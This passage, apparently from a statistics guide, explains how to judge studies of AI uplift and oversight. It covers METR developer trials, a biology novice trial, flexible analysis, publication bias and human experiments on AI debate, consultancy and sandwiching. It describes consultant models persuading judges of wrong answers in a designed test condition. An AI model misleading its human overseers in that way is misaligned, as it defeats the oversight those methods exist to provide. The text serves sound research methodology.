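Developers could also bias the result after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest tasks assigned to be done without AI, working by hand looks faster than it is. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

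METR's public data are of limited use for estimating the size of the bias. An outside analyst estimated a 12% time saving on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. But the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no measure of uncertainty. More importantly, the data can't be used to measure how AI would have affected tasks that nobody submitted.

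METR's best guess is that AI sped these developers up, and by more than the raw results suggest. That is reasonable, but it rests mainly on interviews and the likely direction of the bias. METR makes a stronger claim in its *Progress Report* (2026), where it says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. In its longer account, METR calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

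### Measuring gains without taking AI away

A survey avoids the problem of asking people to give up AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People may use AI to speed up tasks that have little value, such as building an elaborate display of minor data.

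With 349 people, sampling error is small, but the survey has two larger problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also had to imagine how they would have worked without AI. The developers in the first trial judged this badly, even after doing half their tasks without AI.

METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged both claims overstated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or too cautious.

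METR's pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI, which is the main reason people refuse to take part. METR also gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

### Testing whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Earlier hands-on trials of whether AI gives novices dangerous laboratory skills were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Yet Paskov and colleagues found that results from trials of AI assistance increasingly inform decisions about releasing models.

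Ten people per group is far too few to rule out a dangerous effect. If 20% of novices succeed without AI and 40% with it, a trial of that size has about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Even seven successes with AI and two without would not be significantly different (p = 0.07). If three people succeeded with AI and two without, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −28 to 48 percentage points.

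A developer can still use such a trial as a reason for caution. If seven people succeed with AI and only two without, adding safeguards may be sensible before anyone knows whether the difference is real, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than a missed danger. A small difference between the groups does not justify deciding against safeguards.

Hong and colleagues ran the much larger Active Site trial, in which 77 novices had AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who scored the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

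The trial had far less power than planned because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given the trial about 90% power. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with 80% power would have required about 320 people per group.

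Whether the result is reassuring depends on whether a reader looks at the ratio of the two success rates or the difference between them. The ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled novices' chances of success. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 6 percentage points, which rules out a gain as large as 15 points.

That distinction affects how much people should have revised their expectations. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the trial's result. The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The trial clearly contradicts the 27%, because the upper confidence limit for the group with AI is about 13%. But it does not rule out the 2.25-fold increase in the success rate that the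 forecasts imply.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A modest revision seems right, because the trial gives good evidence that novices found the work harder than expected but much weaker evidence about how much AI helps them.

Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress, which gives more information when few people finish. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the group with AI had a higher completion rate than the group without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the same people contributed to every step and had to pass the early steps in a task to reach the later ones. In a model that combined results across tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times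 as high with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

### Participants who leave

Dropout can undo the benefit of randomization. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants quit early or missed too many sessions. For one of the individual tasks, the way the researchers treated these people determined whether the result was significant:

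| Participants counted | Success with AI | Success without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Only those with good attendance | 80% | 63% | 0.025 |

The analysis of everyone is safer because chance alone decided who was in each group, while AI could have affected who attended after assignment. Dropout was similar in the two groups (13 people with AI and 12 without), so any bias is probably small. However, both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only results in favor of AI, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. This was also one of several tasks.

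Unequal dropout can cause a large bias, even in a trial with thousands of people. Suppose AI makes no difference to success, and 40 of 100 people in each group would succeed if everyone stayed. In the group without AI, half of the 60 who would fail give up and leave. In the other group, the chatbot encourages people to continue, so only six of the 60 leave. Among those who remain, the success rate is 57% without AI and 43% with it, so the chatbot appears to do harm when it has no effect on success.

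Participants also choose how much to use the AI. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did not do better, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between AI use and success. But people who are stuck may ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. The interval for the odds of success is also wide, running from a 29% reduction to almost a threefold increase.

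### One trial against 106 experiments

Some trials give clearly positive results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt-collection cases for legal defects. Those with an AI assistant, which cited passages from the case files, were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it, and both differences were highly significant.

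The small p-values do not show that court staff would benefit as much as the students did. Worledge and colleagues consider their test conservative because the students had more time than staff, who spend about four minutes on a case. More time should improve unaided work and leave less for the AI to add. But staff in a hurry might check the citations less carefully and accept more of the AI's mistakes.

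A meta-analysis can put a single trial in context. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

This is consistent with the law trial, which made a different comparison. Worledge and colleagues compared people using AI with people working alone, and in the meta-analysis people also tended to do better with AI than without it. Whether the law students did better than the assistant would have alone is a separate question. A court that insists on human review needs to know whether AI helps the reviewer, but a developer deciding whether human oversight improves an AI system's decisions needs to compare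 people working with the AI against the AI alone.

Results also varied widely by task. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance on decision tasks, while results were better on tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues is an exception, since the model was better than the participants and they still beat its score by using it. A new trial is therefore better compared with experiments on similar tasks than with the overall average.

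### When the model is out of date

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than current ones. If people add less as AI improves, AI working alone may now compare even more favorably with AI working with a person. But current models can also explain their answers and respond to questions, which might help people catch their mistakes. Adding more experiments from the same years would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which of these changes matters more.

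Individual trials go out of date too. The Center for Global Development notes that a trial can take two years or longer, and that the model it tested may no longer be available when the results come out. In METR's first trial, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and worked on one task at a time. Domenic later thought that running several AI agents in parallel and reviewing their work would be more promising. That trial was not set up to measure this way of working.

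The model can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants each new model from three companies as it came out. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The result therefore reflects a mix of models, mostly older than these two, and is little evidence of what novices could have done with eight weeks of GPT-5.

People also need time to learn how to use a new model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. METR notes that outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial conducted soon after a model's release could therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

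METR's post about the trial proposes running similar trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. If a later trial found a larger danger, a company could still strengthen the safeguards on a model it controls, but not on one whose weights anyone can download. A trial of such a model therefore has to come before release.

Researchers running later trials can reuse the tasks and scoring methods, but they should recruit a new group to work without AI each time. Comparing people using a new model with the 76 who worked without AI in 2025 would be cheaper, but the new recruits might differ in background or motivation. Only five of those 76 people succeeded, so the true success rate without AI could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, and that uncertainty would affect every later comparison with them.

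## Finding choices made after the data and results left unpublished

A p-value is accurate only if the researchers would have run and reported the same test whatever the data had shown. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data will get significant results more than 5% of the time when there is no effect. If they also leave studies without significant results unpublished, readers will see mostly positive findings. Choices about analysis often leave traces in a paper and its supporting files, but unpublished studies are much harder to detect.

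### How flexible analysis produces false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, demonstrated the problem with an experiment that seemed to show that a Beatles song makes people younger. They first reported that 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

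The result is less impressive in the full account, which includes 34 students and a third song. Simmons and colleagues tested the results after every ten or so students, without deciding in advance when to stop. They also asked roughly ten other questions that they could have used as outcomes or adjustments. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

They also simulated experiments with 20 people per condition and no true effect, and counted how often a flexible researcher could find at least one significant result.

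| What the researcher can do | Equivalent in a debate experiment | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Report either of two related outcomes, or their average | Use judges' accuracy or their confidence in the right answer | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per condition if the first test is not significant | Recruit more judges | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | Adjust for whether judges have debated before | 11.7% |
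| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | Leave out one of the comparison conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | | 60.7% |

Stopping as soon as a result is significant can raise the false-positive rate more than the second row suggests. A researcher who starts with 10 people per condition and tests after each addition, up to 50 per condition, has a 22% chance of a false positive.

Dropping participants after seeing the results can also produce false positives, though Simmons and colleagues did not simulate it. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, tried 12 ways of identifying outliers and found that a researcher free to use any of them would have a false-positive rate of almost 30%. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* found that a choice of three methods doubled the false-positive rate and a choice of six tripled it. In a survey that Stefan and Schönbrodt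 cite, 38% of researchers admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how the exclusion changed the results.

A larger sample doesn't prevent false positives from testing many outcomes, but it does limit how large a false effect can look. If the methods don't differ and a study tests ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, however many people take part. If judges are right 75% of the time under both methods, a gap between them has to reach about 12 percentage points to be significant with 100 judgments per condition, but less than 4 with 1,100.

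Flexible analysis may also do less harm than the false-positive rates suggest. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several ways of removing outliers also gives a researcher more chances to detect real effects. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes to the rules of debate, 40% of the significant findings from small studies were real. If flexibility doubled both the power and the false-positive rate, that share would still be 40%. The large studies already had 80% power, which could rise only to 100%, so the share of their significant findings that were real would fall from 80% to at most 71%.

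### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data without favoring any answer. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses with its usual methods, and no two teams analyzed the data the same way.

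On one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and on three others only 6% did. On the remaining five, 21% to 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams found support for each hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted a positive answer could have defended one on any of them with a method that real teams used.

*The Failure of Blobology* (Hanson, 2022) argues against treating this study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, noting that agreement reaches 80% when shared negative answers count. That figure restates the same result in terms of agreement instead of disagreement, and much of the agreement comes from the three hypotheses that almost every team rejected. But the teams' brain maps were more alike than their yes-or-no answers, and combining the maps produced a consensus about which regions were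 active.

Brain scans allow far more analysis choices than a record of whether judges were right, but analysts can also disagree about simpler data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one social-science hypothesis. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the difference. Agreement was higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of another brain-imaging method, where at least 80% of the 38 analyses agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses.

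### Where to look in an alignment study

When an answer key settles who was right, researchers have fewer choices in the analysis, but many remain in the setup.

| Choice | How it can favor debate | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which judges pass screening | Removing weak judges from the debate group raises its score | Numbers recruited and analyzed in each condition, and filters in the code |
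| Which items stay in | Dropping "ambiguous" questions after judges have answered can remove debate's failures | Number of items in the paper and in the released data |
| When the prompts become final | Researchers may keep improving the AI debaters' prompts but not the consultant's | Dates of changes to the prompt files |
| Which comparison to feature | Debate looks better against a weak alternative | Full list of conditions in the appendix, and earlier versions of the abstract |

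Excluding a few participants can change a study's conclusion. Suppose 20 judges in each condition answer five questions each, and are right 82 times out of 100 with debate and 75 with consultancy (p = 0.23). The researcher then notices that two judges in the debate group rushed and got only one question right each. Without them, the debate group is right 80 times out of 90, and the p-value is 0.01. Removing people who rush is reasonable, but the researcher should set the rule beforehand and apply it to both groups. Simmons and colleagues would also require the researcher to report the result with everyone included. Bowman and colleagues disclosed the unaided scores of the two people they dropped, so readers can estimate how much the exclusion mattered.

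Choosing a prompt after seeing the results can inflate its measured accuracy. If a researcher tries five equally good debate prompts on 100 judgments each and keeps the best, its measured accuracy will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions with new judges removes this bias.

A reader can check whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other. For instance, an accuracy of 84% cannot come from 20 judgments, because 16 correct answers make 80% and 17 make 85%. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite earlier work which found that sample sizes often didn't match the reported tests, even in articles that mentioned no exclusions. Simmons and colleagues suggest that researchers write "only" when listing what they did, as in "one of only two conditions," so that anyone hiding a third condition would have to make a false statement.

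An appendix that reproduces the questionnaire shows what else the researchers measured. If judges rated their confidence after every answer and the paper never mentions confidence, a reader can ask what happened to those ratings. Code may contain other clues, such as an unused column of data or an unusual exclusion cutoff. A cutoff of 47 seconds needs more explanation than one of 30 or 60. The code's history, if public, can show whether the cutoff changed after data collection.

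A reader can check whether the main outcome changed by comparing a paper with its registration and earlier versions. Preprint servers usually keep old versions, so the reader can also compare the number of participants and the claim in each abstract. Changes to outcomes are common even in medicine. According to an analysis that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, 47% of Cochrane reviews, which summarize medical evidence, had made a major change to their outcomes since the protocol. A change may have a good reason, such as a reviewer's request, so the reader should look for the result under the original plan before suspecting the researchers.

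### Twenty studies with three published

Publication bias can mislead readers even when every researcher follows a fixed plan. Suppose 20 groups each run the small debate study from earlier, with 100 judgments per condition and a true gap of 5 points. An idealized simulation, which spaces the 20 results as chance would on average, gives these gaps in percentage points:

−7, −3, −2, −1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 13, 17

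Only the last three are significant. If the other 17 stay unpublished, readers will see three studies that agree, with an average gap of 14 points. Pooling those three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21 points, which excludes the true value. Pooling all 20 would have given the right answer, with an interval of about 2 to 8 points. Even if debate had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 studies was significant.

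A long run of significant results can be suspicious. Even if the true gap were 14 points, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 75% of the time. It would be unremarkable for three such studies to all find one, but ten would all do so only about 5% of the time.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

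Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, a 96% success rate would require an average power of 96%, far more than small studies usually have. Researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain some of the difference in success rates. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference comes from publication bias and how much from flexible analysis, because registered reports restrict both.

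### Measurements in machine learning and human-AI research

High rates of positive results also occur outside psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard methods. Of these, 76 claimed to beat a standard method and four reported doing worse. Sixty of the 76 had used a weak comparison, such as a slow or needlessly precise version of the standard method. Three papers gave the result against a weaker method in the abstract and mentioned the result against a stronger one only later. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger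 methods, machine learning did worse in seven. These studies had no human participants, but an oversight study could have the same flaw if it compared debate only with judges who get no help.

Meta-analysts often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that, without publication bias, large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter evenly on both sides, which gives the plot a funnel shape. If small studies with null results are missing, one side has a gap and the remaining small studies report larger effects than the large ones. Egger's test checks for that pattern, and the trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing.

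Evidence that results have gone unpublished in human-AI research is mixed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone, but smaller experiments reported larger gains (p < 0.001). A trim-and-fill analysis found no missing studies, though Vaccaro and colleagues say this does not settle whether results went unpublished.

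The pattern could have another cause. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, and if studies of crowd workers also tend to be larger, small studies would show bigger gains even if every result were published. A preference for publishing successes cannot easily explain the paper's other main finding, that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found asymmetric funnel plots, a possible sign of publication bias, for two of three types of outcome. By contrast, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), on generative AI in mathematics teaching, reports weak evidence against publication bias, and *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) reports minimal risk of it.

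A symmetrical funnel plot is only weak evidence against publication bias. In a field where researchers disagree, significant results in both directions may get published while null results do not, which leaves the plot symmetrical but sparse in the middle. This could happen with trials of AI and productivity, since both a large speed-up and a slowdown attract attention. Tests for asymmetry also need a fair number of studies. The meta-analysis of human-agent interaction used them only for outcomes with at least ten studies, so they are little use for an oversight method with three or four human experiments.

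### Incentives in alignment research

There are plausible reasons why alignment research might have the same problems, but it is hard to show how much each one matters. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results but gives no count.

Conference deadlines could encourage researchers to stop collecting data once a result looks good, though this is conjecture. A deadline can also be a good stopping rule. Simmons and colleagues accept a plan to collect as much data as possible before the end of a semester, provided the researchers choose it in advance. The problem arises when a team submits if the result is significant by the deadline and otherwise keeps recruiting for the next conference.

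Companies that study their own products control both the data and the decision to publish. They have a reason to hold back results that make a product look unsafe, but outsiders cannot count studies that a company never announced, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence either way. Researchers could also face the opposite pressure, because a striking example of a model misbehaving can build a safety researcher's reputation. It therefore helps to ask which result would have been easier to publish, which in alignment may be either success or failure.

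The data on fast publication are better, but they cover only volume. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited how often each person can submit papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which explains the decision, reports 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October. These figures cover many fields and do not show what share of papers report positive results. The larger volume could even include more null results than before, though each paper may get less scrutiny.

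Researchers also get little credit for repeating someone else's study. Simmons and colleagues wrote in 2011 that prestigious journals seldom published null findings or exact replications. Forums and preprint servers make both easier to publish, because researchers don't have to convince an editor that a null result is interesting. METR's second developer trial and the Active Site trial show that some null results are published, but we can't tell from them how many are not.

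### Open data and preregistration

Public data let other people check the researchers' choices and conclusions, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's time horizons and Recchia and colleagues did with the chatbot experiment. Simmons and colleagues doubted that open data would solve the problem, because few readers have time to reanalyze a paper and a researcher can leave a whole condition out of the released files. Lack of time is less of an obstacle now that AI agents can help with the checking. In *AutoAnalysis*, a second AI model checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, although the true share of papers with an error could be as high as about 10%. But agents also make it easy for researchers to try hundreds of analyses on their own data before reporting one.

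Preregistration restricts those choices only if someone compares the plan with the paper. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues), which had credited preregistration and similar practices with making new findings replicate well. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project had not set out to study replicability, and that the researchers had not preregistered the relevant analyses, although they claimed they had. The retraction notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data."

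In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. According to the paper, its pilot studies were also preregistered, but a search of the project's files found only a handful of those registrations. Two reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication. One reader replied to the post that many published papers have similar faults and that the journal held this one to a higher standard. Jessica largely agrees but still thinks the retraction was right.

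The retraction shows only that this paper had not established that preregistration improves research; preregistration may still do so. The project's public files made it possible to find the discrepancies, but acting on them took outside critics and an investigation of more than seven months. The equivalent check for a single alignment study can take a few minutes. A reader can confirm that the registration is dated before the first data and see whether its main outcome and rules for excluding people match those in the paper.

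## Comparing an oversight result with later attempts to repeat it

A reader who finds no fault in a study's analysis can still ask whether anyone else got the same result. Researchers seldom repeat oversight experiments exactly, so the reader usually has to rely on studies that differ from the original in several ways at once.

### Rerunning, reanalyzing and testing in a new setting

Researchers can check a result in three ways, and each can reveal different problems.

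| Check | What stays the same | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Materials and procedure | A result that came from chance or an unusual sample | A flaw in the procedure, which the rerun copies |
| Reanalysis | The data | A mistake in the analysis, or another explanation for the result | Luck in the original sample, which is still in the data |
| New setting | Only the idea | Whether the idea works with other questions, people or models | Why it failed, if it fails |

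Success in a new setting is the most useful outcome, because it shows that the idea doesn't depend on one set of questions. A failure there is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the original result may have been wrong or the new setting may lack something the method needs. Most of the human experiments on debate are tests in new settings.

### Human experiments on debate

The two earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Workers did better when they also had quotations picked out by the writers, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

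Low power is an unlikely explanation. In the released data, three workers judged each of about 1,470 questions in each condition, which makes about 4,400 judgments per condition. Even with a design effect of 2, that is enough to detect a gain of about 4 percentage points. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format instead, because the two writers had worked separately and had not answered each other's arguments.

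They tested this suspicion in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not significant. This null result is weaker evidence than the first, because the reported statistics imply that only 13 judges contributed to the test.

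*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection of stories but got a positive result. The debaters were AI models, and the judges could not see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

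Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate, with a p-value of 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript and 0.048 when they could ask questions along the way. If those tests treated every judgment as independent, the result for finished transcripts would stay significant with a design effect of up to 2.8, but the other would lose significance at 1.02. All the judges worked from the same 47 questions, so the number of questions limits the result more than the number of judgments does.

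Two later teams used material other than stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which used little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged only one session, so repeated answers from the same person were not a problem. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

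Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But a significant change in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy. With groups of that size, the gap in final accuracy is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing (confidence interval 47% to 68%). Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0.

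| Study | Judges | Items | Debaters | Comparison condition | Accuracy, debate against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | About 1,470 story questions, 90 seconds with the text | People | Text and quotations without arguments | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16, from 32 | Story questions, 5 minutes with the text | People | Text and quotations without arguments | 72% against 75% |
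| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Story questions, text hidden | People | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, from 30 | 47 story questions, text hidden | GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 for debate, 68 for consultancy | 121 COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | Consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | About 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | 100 pairs of statements on science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | Consultancy | 57.6% against 48.8% |

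### How the choice of judges could favor debate

In the COVID-19 study, all 68 judges did consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for debate, using performance measures that favored thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate score therefore comes from a better group of judges than the consultancy score does, a weakness that isn't visible in the headline figures.

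Suppose the judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the researchers drop the least accurate quarter. The average accuracy of those who remain will be roughly 4 points higher, even if debate does nothing. The effect here was probably smaller, because thoughtful judges are not always accurate. Practice could add to the effect, since these judges had questioned an AI consultant about several COVID-19 claims before they saw a debate.

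Judges in both conditions also recorded an answer before each session. Those first answers were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions. Subtracting that difference reduces the advantage of debate from 10.1 points to 8.3, so the selected judges' prior knowledge of COVID-19 doesn't explain most of the advantage. They may still have read more carefully, which the first answers wouldn't show because careful reading would help only once the session began.

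Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which had not been selected or given practice, and these did better with debate too, by 19 points for one small model. This makes it less likely that selection explains the whole human result, though AI judges may respond to debate differently from people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, for example, debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 85% to 90% and appeared to lower another's from 85% to 79%. A better check would compare the 51 people's debate scores with their own earlier consultancy scores, which would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

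Screening is less of a problem in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and in the two-turn study, because those researchers chose their judges before the comparison began. Screening beforehand can raise all the scores above what ordinary people would achieve, but it doesn't favor one condition.

Rahman and colleagues also report that debate helped people with mainstream views on COVID-19 more than it helped skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the first group and 5 for the second, but their own test of this interaction was not significant (p = 0.13).

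### Why the debate results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared debate with. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, and people often believe them. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing against it kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by misleading people less, even if they learn no more from it than from the evidence alone. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with evidence alone and found no gain, so their results and the later ones could all be correct.

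Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story and click on a quotation to find it there, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges depended entirely on the debaters for evidence. Their large gain over the 60% baseline may come mostly from the quotations, which also helped in the earlier experiments. Giving judges both sides' verified quotations without any arguments would test this.

Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The science experiment is consistent with this, since it had no hidden text to quote from and accuracy after debate was 30 points lower than in their experiment. The questions and judges also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

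Three other explanations are weaker. Adding a round of rebuttals didn't help, so their absence is unlikely to explain the first null result. Michael and colleagues also used human debaters and found that debate had an advantage over consultancy, so human debaters can't be the reason either. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of training, which may have raised their scores, but the COVID-19 judges had far less and showed a similar gap.

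All four comparisons with consultancy give debate an advantage of about 10 points, which is encouraging because the topics, debaters and judges varied so much. The close match is partly luck, because results with standard errors of 3 to 8 points would normally differ more. The teams also overlap, as Samuel Bowman co-wrote the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and Julian Michael co-wrote the COVID-19 study. The study by Carro and colleagues shares no authors with the others, but its estimate is the least precise of the four.

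The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one advocate who is wrong half the time. A developer would want to know whether debate works better than asking a good model, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that chooses which answer to defend.

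### Asking a model for help

Recchia and colleagues also tested the idea behind the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They preregistered a prediction of the same result. Their 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's own answer was right for three of the four questions.

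The result was the opposite of the prediction. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward, with a confidence interval from 68% to 74%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Recchia and colleagues tested the result in a new setting rather than rerunning the original study. Bowman and colleagues had a handful of participants who each answered 200 questions, while Recchia and colleagues used crowd workers who each answered four. More importantly, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know anything about. This matters because participants in the original study may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the original exam data suggests this, since longer conversations went with lower accuracy.

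With that strategy, Bowman and colleagues' participants could have achieved their whole gain without catching any of the model's mistakes. They scored 57% alone on four-option questions. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. To reach their assisted score of 75% by taking the model's answers on the rest, they needed it to be right on only 56% of those questions. It was right on 66% overall.

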